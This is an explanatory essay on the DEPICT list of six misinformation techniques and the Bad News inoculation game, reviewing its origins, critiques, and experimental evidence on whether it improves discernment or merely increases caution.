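# DEPICT: Sander van der Linden's six techniques of manipulation

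## The six techniques and the case for teaching them

DEPICT is a list of six techniques that people commonly use to spread misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, whether or not it is intended to deceive. The letters stand for discrediting, emotion, polarization, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleague Jon Roozenbeek teach the list through *Bad News*, a free browser game in which the player runs a fake news site. They want people to recognise the methods behind misleading posts, so that nobody has to refute every falsehood separately.

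### Inoculation, from single issues to techniques

The game applies inoculation theory, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. *Inoculation Theory and Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2021) traces his interest to official fears that foreign propagandists would brainwash American soldiers. McGuire proposed exposing people to a weakened form of the opposing argument, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. The more obvious remedy was to give them more arguments for what they already believed. An inoculation begins with a warning that someone will try to mislead you, which gives you a reason to pay attention. It then refutes a mild example to supply you with counterarguments. Inoculation is one form of what researchers now call "prebunking", which is any preparation people receive before they meet misinformation.

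McGuire worked with beliefs so widely held that people seldom hear them challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, cite a 2010 meta-analysis in which the average effect of inoculation against persuasion was a Cohen's d of 0.43. Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. The meta-analysis predates most of the research on online misinformation.

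*Psychological Inoculation Against Fake News* (van der Linden and Roozenbeek, 2020) describes how van der Linden and colleagues tried the method in 2017 on climate change, a subject on which Americans already disagreed. The 2,167 participants estimated how many climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. Those who read that 97% do raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished when participants also saw a petition supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists who disagree. A short warning about politically motivated groups preserved roughly a third of the gain. A fuller inoculation, which pointed out that the signatories included Charles Darwin and the Spice Girls, preserved about two-thirds.

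This was issue-based inoculation, which prepares people for particular false claims on one topic. It is hard to scale because nobody can write a refutation in advance for every falsehood on the internet. Technique-based inoculation prepares people for a method of misleading, whatever the topic. Roozenbeek and van der Linden add that a teacher of techniques doesn't have to decide what counts as fact, and so may seem less biased than a fact-checker. In their 2021 report, they therefore judge content by whether it is manipulative, not by whether it is true. One of their examples is a *Chicago Tribune* headline from April 2021 about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nothing in the headline was false, but it encouraged readers to blame the vaccine when nobody yet knew the cause of death. The example illustrates their point about truth well, but it is harder to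 say which of the six techniques the headline uses, unless a hint of danger counts as an appeal to emotion.

### What the six techniques are

The definitions below follow Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, the first large study of the online game. The example posts are invented, and all concern the water supply of an imaginary town called Northbridge because the techniques don't depend on the subject.

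| Technique | Definition | Invented post |
|---|---|---|
| Discrediting | Deflecting an accusation of bias by attacking the critic, or denying any wrongdoing | "The 'fact-checkers' going after our water story are paid liars. Ignore them." |
| Emotion | Playing deliberately on basic feelings such as fear, anger or empathy, to win attention or frame an issue | "My little girl cried when I filled her glass this morning. What are they doing to our children?" |
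| Polarization | Artificially amplifying tensions that already exist between groups, to gain support for one side or hostility to the other | "Hillside gets the clean water and we get the dregs. Those people have always despised us." |
| Impersonation | Posing as a real person or organisation by copying its appearance, for example with a slightly altered username | From "Northbridge Water Offical", under the company's logo: "Do NOT drink tap water tonight." |
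| Conspiracy | Creating or spreading an alternative explanation of events in which a small, usually malicious, secret elite controls them | "Three councillors, one chemical firm and a report nobody may read. Who really runs the water plant?" |
| Trolling | Using bait to provoke a reaction from an audience, often with the help of the other techniques | "If you still drink from the tap you deserve whatever you catch. Go on, cry about it." |

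The categories overlap. The invented conspiracy post also stirs up anger, and trolling by definition uses the other techniques. Impersonation depends on who is really behind an account rather than on the text itself, so a reader often cannot detect it from the wording.

None of the definitions requires the content to be false. DROG's *Information Sheet* (2018), a teachers' guide to the game from the Dutch group that helped make it, describes emotional content as "not necessarily 'fake' or 'real'". The game's lesson on polarization has players take a real local story, such as a chemical spill, and exaggerate it.

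### Where the list came from

Before the online game, Roozenbeek and van der Linden tried a card game on 95 pupils at a Dutch high school. The University of Cambridge described the trial in *Fake news vaccine online game may inoculate by simulating propaganda tactics* (2018). Pupils took one of four roles (alarmist, denier, conspiracy theorist or clickbait monger) and distorted a government fact sheet on asylum seekers. The online version introduced the six techniques. DROG, an organisation working against disinformation, launched it in Dutch in November 2017 and, with the Cambridge researchers, in English in February 2018.

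DROG described the six as "partially based" on a NATO-linked report, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden cite the same report in 2019 for their "six strategies commonly used in the spread of misinformation". The report is by Agarwal, Bandeli and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Hydra*, who wrote it for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. Their table of tactics has eight entries:

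- broad data collection
- targeted data collection
- false content
- emotional content
- flooding the information environment
- false amplification, which makes a message look more popular than it is
- impersonation of people
- impersonation of organisations

Of the six DEPICT techniques, only emotion and impersonation come directly from this table. Polarization, conspiracy, discrediting and trolling are not in it, and the 2019 paper relies on separate academic studies for them. "Partially" was therefore accurate, and the 2019 citation, which omits the word, makes the report look like a fuller source than it is.

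The makers stopped at six because a 15-minute game cannot cover everything. They chose the strategies they took to be the most common, but gave no count to support this. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, make the same complaint about inoculation research in general, that researchers picked the techniques without measuring how common they were.

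The contents of the list also changed between publications. The 2019 paper also calls discrediting "deflecting blame" and "deflection". It puts building echo chambers (closed circles of people who share a view) under conspiracy and false amplification under trolling, while DROG's sheet and the 2020 chapter put false amplification under polarization. Polarization at first concerned the political left and right, but by 2019 it covered any groups in society. These changes are small, but a result for "polarization" or "trolling" may not cover quite the same material in every study.

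The acronym came later than the game. The text of the 2020 chapter covers eight strategies in the six lessons and does not use the word DEPICT. Roozenbeek and colleagues spelled it out in 2022 as the name of an existing categorisation. A year later, in *Foolproof*, his book for general readers, van der Linden called the techniques the "Six Degrees of Manipulation". The extract that his university published lists only five, leaving out discrediting, but Christie Aschwanden's review of the book in Undark, *How Misinformation Acts Like a Virus* (2023), lists all six. Later teaching videos have used other lists. The five techniques in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* include emotional language and personal attacks, but also false dilemmas, scapegoating and incoherent argument.

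### How *Bad News* teaches a technique

The player reads a short text or image on a simulated Twitter feed and chooses a response from a few options. Two meters show the effect on the player's followers and credibility. Both rise when the player does what a real producer of misinformation would do. The player loses followers or credibility by lying too blatantly, posting something ridiculous or behaving like a responsible journalist. The game ends if credibility reaches zero; otherwise the number of followers is the final score. The player therefore has to choose posts that are provocative enough to spread but plausible enough to keep credibility above zero.

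Each technique has its own scenario and earns the player a badge. The conspiracy scenario, which DROG describes in detail, shows players that insinuation works better than invention. The player first has to pick from a set of absurd theories, such as that schools have dropped cursive writing so that people will stop reading the *Communist Manifesto*, and followers jeer. The player then tries a subject closer to real conspiracy theories, either a United Nations plan for sustainable development or the World Health Organization's vaccination programmes. This time the player scores by casting doubt on the official account and asking leading questions, and loses points for going too far.

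The discrediting scenario begins when a fact-checker debunks the player's theory. Players lose points if they apologize, but win followers back if they deny everything or attack the fact-checker. Trolling comes last and combines the other five techniques. The player casts doubt on the cause of a plane crash, poses as a victim's relative or fakes a photograph, and uses an army of bots to attack the investigators until their chairman resigns. Players can usually choose whether their site attacks targets of the left or of the right, such as big corporations or the government. The designers included this choice to keep the game politically balanced.

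The game has to give players a weakened dose of manipulation, or it would simply spread misinformation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren (2020), in *Prebunking interventions based on "inoculation" theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation*, explain that the examples should be strong enough to hold attention but not convincing enough to fool anyone. They therefore use fictional posts, humour and heavy exaggeration. McGuire's classic treatments gave people the refutation to read, while players of *Bad News* figure out for themselves how the manipulation works. McGuire expected this "active" inoculation to be stronger, but later studies have not always found that it is, as van der Linden and Roozenbeek acknowledge in a note to their chapter.

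### Four claims behind the approach

Van der Linden and Roozenbeek argue for teaching techniques across several publications. The four claims below are a reconstruction of their argument, not a list they give themselves.

1. Particular falsehoods change, but the techniques recur.
2. The techniques are commoner in misleading content than in reliable content.
3. People who have learned a technique recognise it in content that is new to them.
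4. This lowers their trust in misleading content without lowering their trust in reliable content.

A lesson about manipulation techniques will outlast a fact-check only if the techniques recur. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that the content of online misinformation is "constantly evolving" while the techniques "largely remain the same", but they offer no measurements. Guo and colleagues have since provided some. They used a language model and two human researchers to sort the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2024, in 51 languages. Thirteen groups of strategies covered more than 99.9% of the claims. The strategies also combined in similar ways across the 15 most common languages, with a median correlation of 0.83 between each language's pattern and the overall pattern. Their frequency varied more. Emotional appeals, for example, appeared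 in 80% of Arabic claims and 62% of English ones. This is good evidence that methods of persuasion recur, but weaker evidence for the DEPICT list in particular, because only two of its six techniques, emotion and conspiracy, appear by name among the 13 groups.

A technique is a useful warning sign only if it is more common in misleading content than in reliable content. If nine in ten misleading posts appeal to emotion, and nine in ten reliable posts do too, spotting the appeal doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Van der Linden writes that the six techniques underpin "nearly all fake news", but this leaves open how common they are in reliable news. He comes closer to a comparison elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Undark quotes. His team analysed hundreds of thousands of tweets and found more negative emotion, above all anger, in those of popular conspiracy theorists than in those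 of popular science communicators. However, the two groups also differ in subject and style, and ordinary political news may fall somewhere between them. The claim also risks being circular, because Roozenbeek and van der Linden's 2021 report defines misinformation as content that uses manipulation techniques, which makes it true by definition that misinformation uses them. Researchers can test the claim only if they sort misleading from reliable content on other grounds.

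Players must also be able to apply what they learn from the game's examples to posts they see elsewhere. Van der Linden told the science writer David Robson (2023), in *If misinformation does behave like a virus*, that people who build their own conspiracy theory in a game later recognise its "building blocks" in theories they have not seen before. The Dutch card-game trial gave an early hint of this, because pupils rated a different article from the one they had worked on. However, both articles were about refugees, so the trial did not show that the lesson carries over to other topics. A more ambitious hope is cross-protection, which is resistance to misinformation that uses none of the techniques taught. When the University of Cambridge announced the game, it spoke of "general immunity", which could mean either cross-protection or recognising the taught techniques on new topics. The case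 for teaching the techniques depends only on people being able to recognise them on new topics.

Recognising the techniques could still do harm if it made people suspicious of everything. A player might rate misleading posts at 3 out of 7 for reliability and genuine news at 6 before the game, then rate them at 2 and 5 afterwards. The player now trusts misinformation less but is no better at telling it from genuine news, an ability psychologists call discernment. Only the player's response bias has changed, meaning the general tendency to call things reliable or unreliable whatever their quality. A study that measured only ratings of misleading posts would count this as a success. For this reason, Roozenbeek and van der Linden included two genuine news posts in their 2019 survey. Players' ratings of those posts barely changed, which the researchers took as a sign that the game does more than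 breed scepticism.

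## Do the six techniques mark out misinformation?

Van der Linden calls the six techniques the "DNA" of misinformation, a structure common to misinformation on any subject. The philosopher Daniel Williams attacked this idea in *The Fake News About Fake News* (2023), his review of *Foolproof* for the Boston Review. He argues that the truth of a claim depends on how the world is, not on any feature of the claim itself. Someone who hears that fraud invalidated the 2020 American presidential election cannot check this by studying the sentence or the rhetoric around it. Most people cannot investigate an election themselves, so they go by what they already believe and how much they trust the source. Williams therefore doubts that anyone can learn to recognise misinformation in general without learning something about the world.

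### Reliable content that uses the same techniques

Williams backs this up with examples for four of the six techniques, leaving out impersonation and trolling. Reliable outlets discredit extremists, and *Foolproof* is itself a long attempt to discredit people who produce misinformation. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech appeals strongly to the emotions. Van der Linden defines polarization in the book as an attempt "to move people away from the political centre", which feminists, anti-racists and campaigners for indigenous rights also try to do. And some conspiracy claims deserve consideration. Williams mentions the claims that senior Catholic clergy covered up child abuse, that the Bush administration lied about Iraqi weapons to win support for a war, and that leading bankers steered policy in their own interest after the 2008 financial crisis.

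Some of these examples fit the names of the techniques better than their definitions. In the 2019 paper on the game, discrediting means deflecting an accusation by attacking the critic, which a newspaper that exposes a fraudster isn't doing. Polarization there means amplifying tensions "artificially", which would exclude most civil rights campaigns. But these narrower definitions are harder to apply, because a reader who sees that a post is divisive usually can't tell whether the division is artificial. The same problem arises with conspiracy theories. Van der Linden separates the bad ones from the reasonable ones by their lack of evidence, which a reader has to look outside the post to check.

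### Manipulation instead of falsehood

The makers of the game reply that they never set out to teach people to tell true from false. For their 2022 paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues chose test posts by technique and accepted that some might contain "a kernel of truth". One of their real examples of emotional language was the headline "Horrific TV show inspiring suicide, says filmmaker". A reader can notice the alarming language without knowing whether the filmmaker was right.

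This avoids the objection about truth, but the makers must establish manipulation instead. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, say that researchers who define misinformation by manipulation must define manipulation too, and then show that somebody is trying to manipulate somebody else, that the attempt succeeds, or that the message is inherently manipulative. Otherwise, they warn, researchers may just be labelling messages they dislike. A respectable newspaper, for example, might print the alarming headline in good faith.

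Williams accepts that the game might serve the modest purpose of making people more alert to certain kinds of manipulation, but he rightly thinks *Foolproof* promises much more. Even for that modest purpose, the techniques must be more common in misleading content than in reliable content, or the alertness wouldn't help readers.

### How much a warning sign is worth

Williams's examples refute the idea that only misinformation uses the techniques, but misinformation could still use them more often than other content does. A technique could then be a useful sign of misinformation, just as smoke is a useful sign of a house fire even though barbecues smoke too. How useful it is depends on how common misleading posts are, what share of them use the technique, and what share of other posts use it.

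Suppose that 5% of the posts in someone's feed are misleading, and that a technique appears in 60% of those and in 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts:

| | Technique present | Technique absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not misleading | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 posts that use the technique, 30 are misleading, or about 14%. The technique is three times as common in misleading posts as in sound ones, but a reader who rejected every post that uses it would reject 190 sound posts along with the 30 misleading ones. A reader who took the technique as a reason to check the source would do better, because the risk that a post is misleading rises from 5% to 14% when the technique is present. The risk falls to under 3% when it is absent.

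A post with the technique would be more likely misleading than not only if the technique appeared in fewer than about 3% of posts that aren't misleading. Hardly any form of emotional language is that rare. A combination of techniques is stronger evidence. If two techniques had these same frequencies and occurred independently, a post that used both would be misleading about 32% of the time. The second technique would add less if the two also tended to appear together in posts that aren't misleading.

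The result also depends heavily on the 5% figure for misleading posts. If half of all posts were misleading, the same technique would correctly signal a misleading post 75% of the time. Williams thinks that outright falsehoods make up a very small share of what most people in well-studied Western countries read, so 5% may be too high for falsehoods. He adds that if misinformation includes anything misleading, it is everywhere, including in the mainstream press. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek also define misinformation broadly. Under their definition, the technique would be right more often, but readers would learn less from finding out that a post is "misleading", because so many posts would be.

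### Comparing misleading and reliable content

Researchers have compared misinformation with reliable news most thoroughly on emotion. For *The fingerprints of misinformation* (2022), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of ESADE Business School analysed more than 92,000 online articles, comparing reliable news with clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours. The misleading articles were ten times more negative in tone. They also relied 37% more on moral values, which he connects with implied threats to the reader's social group. Such threats are close to polarization, so the study bears on two of the six techniques, emotion and polarization.

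The differences are probably real, but "ten times" may make them sound larger than they are. *Searching for the Truth*, Hester, Barrios and colleagues' student summary of the study, puts the average tone of reliable news at about −0.19, very close to neutral, so a score ten times as negative could still be modest. Hate speech, which is hostile by definition, was the most negative category and must have raised the overall figure.

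The labels are a bigger worry. According to Hester and colleagues, contributors to the database labelled 194 whole websites, not individual articles, partly by looking for suspicious words in titles and inconsistent style. If they labelled a site partly for its style, we should expect its style to differ from that of reliable news. The averages also don't show what share of articles on each side make an emotional appeal, which we need for the calculation above.

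Other research also finds more emotional language in misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2023), a consensus statement by van der Linden and other psychologists for the American Psychological Association, cites a systematic review of 15 studies, 14 of which found more emotional argument in health misinformation than in factual information. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* (2025) reports that false stories about COVID-19 used emotional and persuasive words more often than factual content did. However, the false stories lacked obvious emotional punctuation, which may have let their writers pass for serious reporters. A reader who has practised on the game's exaggerated examples might miss this subtler emotion.

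None of this work measures discrediting, impersonation or trolling. Carrasco-Farré's study includes conspiracy only as a category of website, and does not compare how often it is used as a technique in misleading and other content. There is therefore decent evidence that emotion is more common in misleading content, some evidence for polarization, and very little for the other four techniques.

How well a technique indicates misinformation may also depend on the topic. In the fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues sorted, the share with an emotional appeal ranged from 39% to 84% by topic. Health claims made up 17% of the total but about a third of those that used conspiracy theories or appeals to fear. A technique's reliability may also change over time. Carrasco-Farré warns that established media are under pressure to copy the emotional style that spreads well online, and each outlet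 that does so makes that style a less reliable sign of misinformation.

### What the list leaves out

Guo and colleagues first identified 48 strategies, then placed 37 of them in their 13 groups. They also counted how many of the fact-checked claims used each of the 48, which allows a rough check on whether the makers of the game picked common techniques. The matches below are approximate and are not Guo and colleagues' own.

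| DEPICT technique | Nearest strategies, with share of claims |
|---|---|
| Discrediting | Character assassination (2.0%) |
| Emotion | Emotional appeal (64.7%); appeal to fear (30.0%) |
| Polarization | Scapegoating (2.1%); us versus them (0.6%); polarization (0.4%) |
| Impersonation | No direct match; false attribution to a reputable source (23.7%) is closest |
| Conspiracy | Conspiracy theory (5.5%); appeal to suspicion (0.4%) |
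| Trolling | No direct match; appeal to ridicule (0.8%) is closest |

Of the six techniques, only emotion is clearly among the most common strategies. Several strategies that DEPICT omits appear far more often than conspiracy theories: appeals to authority (50.2%), cherry-picking (20.4%), missing context (11.4%), exaggeration (11.2%) and the suggestion that everybody already agrees (11.2%). *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024) cites a systematic review that found a similar set of common features: logical fallacies and misrepresentation, cherry-picking, fake experts, impossible expectations and conspiracy theories. Of these, only conspiracy theories are on the DEPICT list.

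The low figures for polarization and discrediting may understate how common these techniques are. A language model assigned up to five strategies to each claim based on its wording, so it could miss a campaign that divides people through hundreds of posts that look harmless individually. Fact-checkers, who choose what to check, may also pass over insults and provocations that contain nothing checkable.

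The count also doesn't show which strategies would make good warning signs. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true, so there was too little reliable content for comparison. Half of the claims appealed to authority, but good journalism routinely quotes authorities too.

Cherry-picking is the most serious omission from the six techniques, and Williams explains why it is hard to teach. The facts in a cherry-picked story are real, but the reader never sees the ones its author left out. Another invented post about the Northbridge water supply might read, "Lead found in three water samples." It could be accurate and still mislead if the company had tested 4,000 samples. Readers couldn't tell this from the wording. A list of techniques that readers can spot will tend to omit the ones that work by concealment, and Williams suspects that the most effective misinformation works this way.

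### Testing a list drawn from data

Guo and colleagues also tested whether knowing the strategies helps people judge claims. In July 2026 they randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. The first group received no briefing, and the second was prompted to think about accuracy. The third read about the 13 groups of strategies and practised on three claims. The fourth had the same lesson plus a reminder that a claim that uses a strategy isn't necessarily false, and the fifth had only the reminder. Everyone then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. Thirteen of the claims were false, all written by a language model.

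The lesson with the reminder widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing (d = 0.15), but this difference was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on topics people said were unfamiliar and 0.04 for claims on familiar ones, though people rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced those ratings. Average belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1 in every group, so the lesson did not make people cynical. These benefits are small for a fairly long lesson. About 15% of participants in the two groups that took it dropped out, compared with 8% elsewhere.

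The same briefings had a much larger effect on language models. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play various American adults and rate 280 claims about events after its training data ended. The gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 points to 1.61 with the strategies alone, and to 2.06 with the reminder added. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the strategies alone. On claims it had no factual basis for judging, its gap fell from 0.88 points to 0.44 because it began rating true claims as doubtful. With the reminder added, the gap rose to 1.96.

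Gemini treated persuasive wording as evidence of falsehood, which is the mistake Williams predicts. The human participants did not make this mistake, even without the reminder. Both experiments used true claims compiled from news outlets and official sources, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the sober style of official writing.

The strategies could help a propagandist too. When Guo and colleagues gave them to a language model that was writing false claims, simulated readers found the claims slightly more believable, rating them 2.94 points instead of 2.68. Briefing the simulated readers more than cancelled this increase. The researchers did not test this on people.

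### Impersonation and trolling

For their 2022 paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues looked for real examples of the six techniques on Hoaxy, a platform from Indiana University for tracking misinformation. They found nothing suitable for impersonation or trolling. They explain that both are common, but that Hoaxy does not feature them as examples of misinformation. They had to search Twitter by hand and read news reports about trolling scams instead.

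This is probably because impersonation and trolling are more things an account does than features of a text. To tell a water company's warning from an impostor's, a reader has to check the username, the account's age or the company's own website. Trolling is a little easier to spot, since some bait is obvious, but a rude remark is trolling only if its author wants to provoke a reaction. An analysis of article text, like Carrasco-Farré's, cannot detect either well.

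Williams's objection is weakest for impersonation. Reliable organisations discredit others, stir emotion and report conspiracies, but they very rarely pretend to be somebody else. Parody accounts and undercover reporters are rare exceptions. Impersonation may therefore be the best warning sign of the six, provided that readers learn to check the account, whereas emotion is easy to see but a poor guide on its own.

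### Whether the techniques persuade

Uscinski and colleagues want researchers to show that supposedly manipulative messages do manipulate people. Nohlen (2026) tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*. In the experiment, 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change, with or without a persuasion technique.

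Three of the seven techniques overlap with DEPICT. Name-calling resembles discrediting, loaded language resembles emotion, and sowing doubt partly resembles both discrediting and conspiracy. The other four are appeals to authority, the black-and-white fallacy (presenting only two options), the bandwagon (saying that everyone agrees) and the thought-terminating cliché (a stock phrase that shuts down discussion). None of the seven corresponds to impersonation or trolling, and the black-and-white fallacy is at most loosely related to polarization.

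On average the techniques slightly reduced agreement, mainly because people agreed less with true statements that used them. Appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones, but neither is on the DEPICT list. Name-calling lowered agreement with both true and false claims, at least in this setting. *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information* (2025), an earlier Joint Research Centre brief on the experiment, gives some of the wording. The name-calling version dismissed "so-called 'experts'" as biased and as paid lobbyists, much as a player of *Bad News* attacks a fact-checker.

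The setting was narrow. The researchers attached standard phrases to statements on a single subject, climate change, and 92% of the participants already accepted that the climate is changing. A skilled propagandist would write something subtler and aim it at people inclined to agree. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with extreme beliefs about climate change responded more strongly to the techniques than others did, so an average over the whole population may hide effects on the people propagandists most want to reach.

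The techniques also serve purposes other than persuasion. By the game's definitions, emotion can be a way to win attention, and trolling aims at a reaction. The American Psychological Association's statement describes a study of more than 125,000 true and false news stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The false ones spread faster and further, and readers responded to them with more surprise, fear and disgust, though this doesn't prove that emotion caused the spread. An infuriating post can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. Nohlen's participants rated only statements that the researchers showed them, so their ratings don't measure how far a post would spread.

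## What the Bad News experiments show

In most experiments with *Bad News*, people rate some posts from 1 to 7, play the game, and then rate posts again. If they give lower ratings to posts that use the six techniques after playing, they may have learned to recognise the techniques in new material, which is the third of the four claims. Researchers disagree about the fourth claim, that trust in reliable posts doesn't also fall.

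### Lower ratings for manipulative posts

Roozenbeek and van der Linden ran the first large test inside the game between February and April 2018. About 14,200 players rated the same posts before and after playing. In one post, an account imitating the television company HBO announced that a pay dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*. Another accused rich bankers of manipulating the price of Bitcoin.

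| Technique | Average rating before | Average rating after | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| Conspiracy | 2.47 | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Discrediting | 2.37 | 1.92 | 0.30 |
| Polarization (later sample of 885) | 2.57 | 2.30 | 0.16 |

The researchers did not test emotion or trolling. The players had chosen to take part, and three-quarters of them were men. The researchers used no control group because they thought it wrong to turn visitors away from a free educational game. It is therefore unclear how much ratings would have fallen if people had rated the same posts twice without playing. The lack of a control group also weakens the finding that the most trusting players benefited most. Their ratings fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.19 for the others, but people who give unusually high ratings once tend to give lower ones the next time, even if they don't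 play.

Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added the missing control group in *Good News about Bad News*. They randomly assigned 198 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris*, and had them rate 18 invented posts, three for each technique. Average ratings fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among *Tetris* players (d = 0.60). The effect ranged from 0.14 for polarization to 0.58 for discrediting. This is good evidence that the game itself lowers trust in posts that use the techniques. *Bad News* players also grew more confident in their judgements (d = 0.52), which is welcome only if those judgements improved.

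### Real posts and cross-protection

Researchers had written the misleading posts in both studies. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues used real ones. In their first experiment, 1,216 players rated one real misleading post for each technique, a false post about COVID-19 and two genuine news posts. The average rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 (d = 0.37). The effects on single posts were smaller, between 0.06 and 0.27, because averaging several ratings removes some of the noise. Players therefore seem to apply what they learn from the game's exaggerated examples to real posts, although this experiment again had no control group. Trust in the genuine posts also fell slightly, from 5.35 to 5.18 (d = 0.10), mostly because of one post about Brexit.

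The second experiment tested cross-protection by having 968 players judge the accuracy of headlines that did not explicitly use any of the six techniques. Each player saw four true and four false headlines before the game and a different eight afterwards. One group started with set A and finished with set B, and the other did the reverse. Across both groups, ratings of false headlines fell from 2.52 to 2.41 (d = 0.10). The fall came entirely from the group that started with set A, as ratings in the other group did not change significantly.

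Much of this difference came from the headlines. Before the game, players found the false headlines in set A more believable than those in set B, so people moving from A to B would probably have given lower ratings even if they hadn't played. It is fairer to compare ratings of the same set by people who had played and people who hadn't. For set A, players' ratings were 0.25 points lower (d = 0.20). For set B there was no significant difference, so the evidence for cross-protection comes only from the four false headlines in set A.

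Roozenbeek and colleagues call the result "partial cross-protection", which overstates it. They suggest a stricter future test that would teach people about one technique, such as conspiracy, and check whether they also resist another, such as impersonation. But weak cross-protection does little to weaken the case for teaching techniques, and a large fall in trust in these headlines might even have indicated general suspicion. We also can't attribute the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.10 to the techniques, because the second experiment used different posts and asked about accuracy instead of reliability.

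### Better judgement or more caution?

To separate discernment from general suspicion, psychologists use signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. Imagine a player who accepts 80% of true posts and 40% of false ones before the game. A common measure of her discernment is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true posts accepted) − z(share of false posts accepted)

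The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 40% into −0.25, so the player's d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Somebody who accepted true and false posts equally often would have a d′ of 0. The table shows two ways the game might change the player.

| | True posts accepted | False posts accepted | d′ |
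|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| After: better discernment | 80% | 25% | 1.52 |
| After: mostly more caution | 65% | 25% | 1.06 |

Both changes look equally good on false posts, but the cautious player also rejects more true ones. In a feed of 1,000 posts where 5% are false, she would reject about 140 more true posts and seven or eight more false ones.

Measuring trust in true posts as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because caution alone can reduce trust in false posts more than in true ones. Suppose another player starts by accepting 95% of true posts and 71% of false ones, then becomes warier and accepts 85% and 48%. His d′ is 1.09 both times, so he is no better at telling true posts from false ones, even though his acceptance of false posts fell by 23 points and his acceptance of true posts by only 10.

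### The 2023 reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this reasoning to five earlier papers. Four were about *Bad News* and one was about *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. They measured discernment with the "area under the curve", which makes fewer assumptions than d′. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

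In the 2019 data, discernment rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the two true posts, which said that Donald Trump wanted a border wall and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players already knew about both, so becoming more suspicious of online posts was unlikely to make them doubt either. Basol and colleagues had used more obscure true posts, such as one about Super Bowl television ratings, but left them out of their published analysis. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, discernment among *Bad News* players did not change significantly (0.73 to 0.75), but the players clearly became more cautious.

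Across all five papers, discernment improved by d = 0.17 among people who played one of the two games and by 0.09 in the control groups. The difference of 0.08 was not significant. Caution rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference. The paper's title is a little too definite, though, because a modest benefit remains possible. Based on the published figures, the true difference in discernment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

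It is also unclear what the extra caution consists of. Players may simply demand more evidence before they give any post a high rating. Or they may also notice the techniques in real news, where Williams argued they often appear. Participants in several of the experiments may also have worked out that most of the posts were false. Basol and colleagues, for example, showed participants 18 false posts and three true ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the *Tetris* players saw the same mixture and their caution increased much less than that of the *Bad News* players.

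### New experiments

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repeats of the *Tetris* experiment, each run by a team of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada, with 353 participants in all. The teams asked participants how true or accurate each of 24 false posts and eight true ones was. In all four versions, *Bad News* lowered belief in false posts. It also lowered belief in true posts by nearly as much (among players, the combined effects were d = 0.58 for false posts and 0.51 for true ones). Only one team found a significantly larger effect on false posts, and the signal detection analysis of the combined data showed that players became more cautious but no better at telling true posts from false ones.

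The experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Graham and colleagues calculate that even if the game had lowered belief in false posts by as much as they observed and had not changed belief in true posts, they would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. But belief in true posts clearly fell, even for those that players had first rated as probably true, so the game did more than make players doubt posts they were already unsure about.

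A study of 1,002 adults in India (Iyengar, Gupta and Priya, 2023) seemed to be the exception. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed its data, they found a substantial gain in discernment (d = 0.45). However, all the participants had seen one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, in the same order, so the second set might have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the study with 150 Indian nationals, showed half of them the two sets in reverse order, and preregistered their main analysis. They found no significant change in discernment (d = 0.04) or caution.

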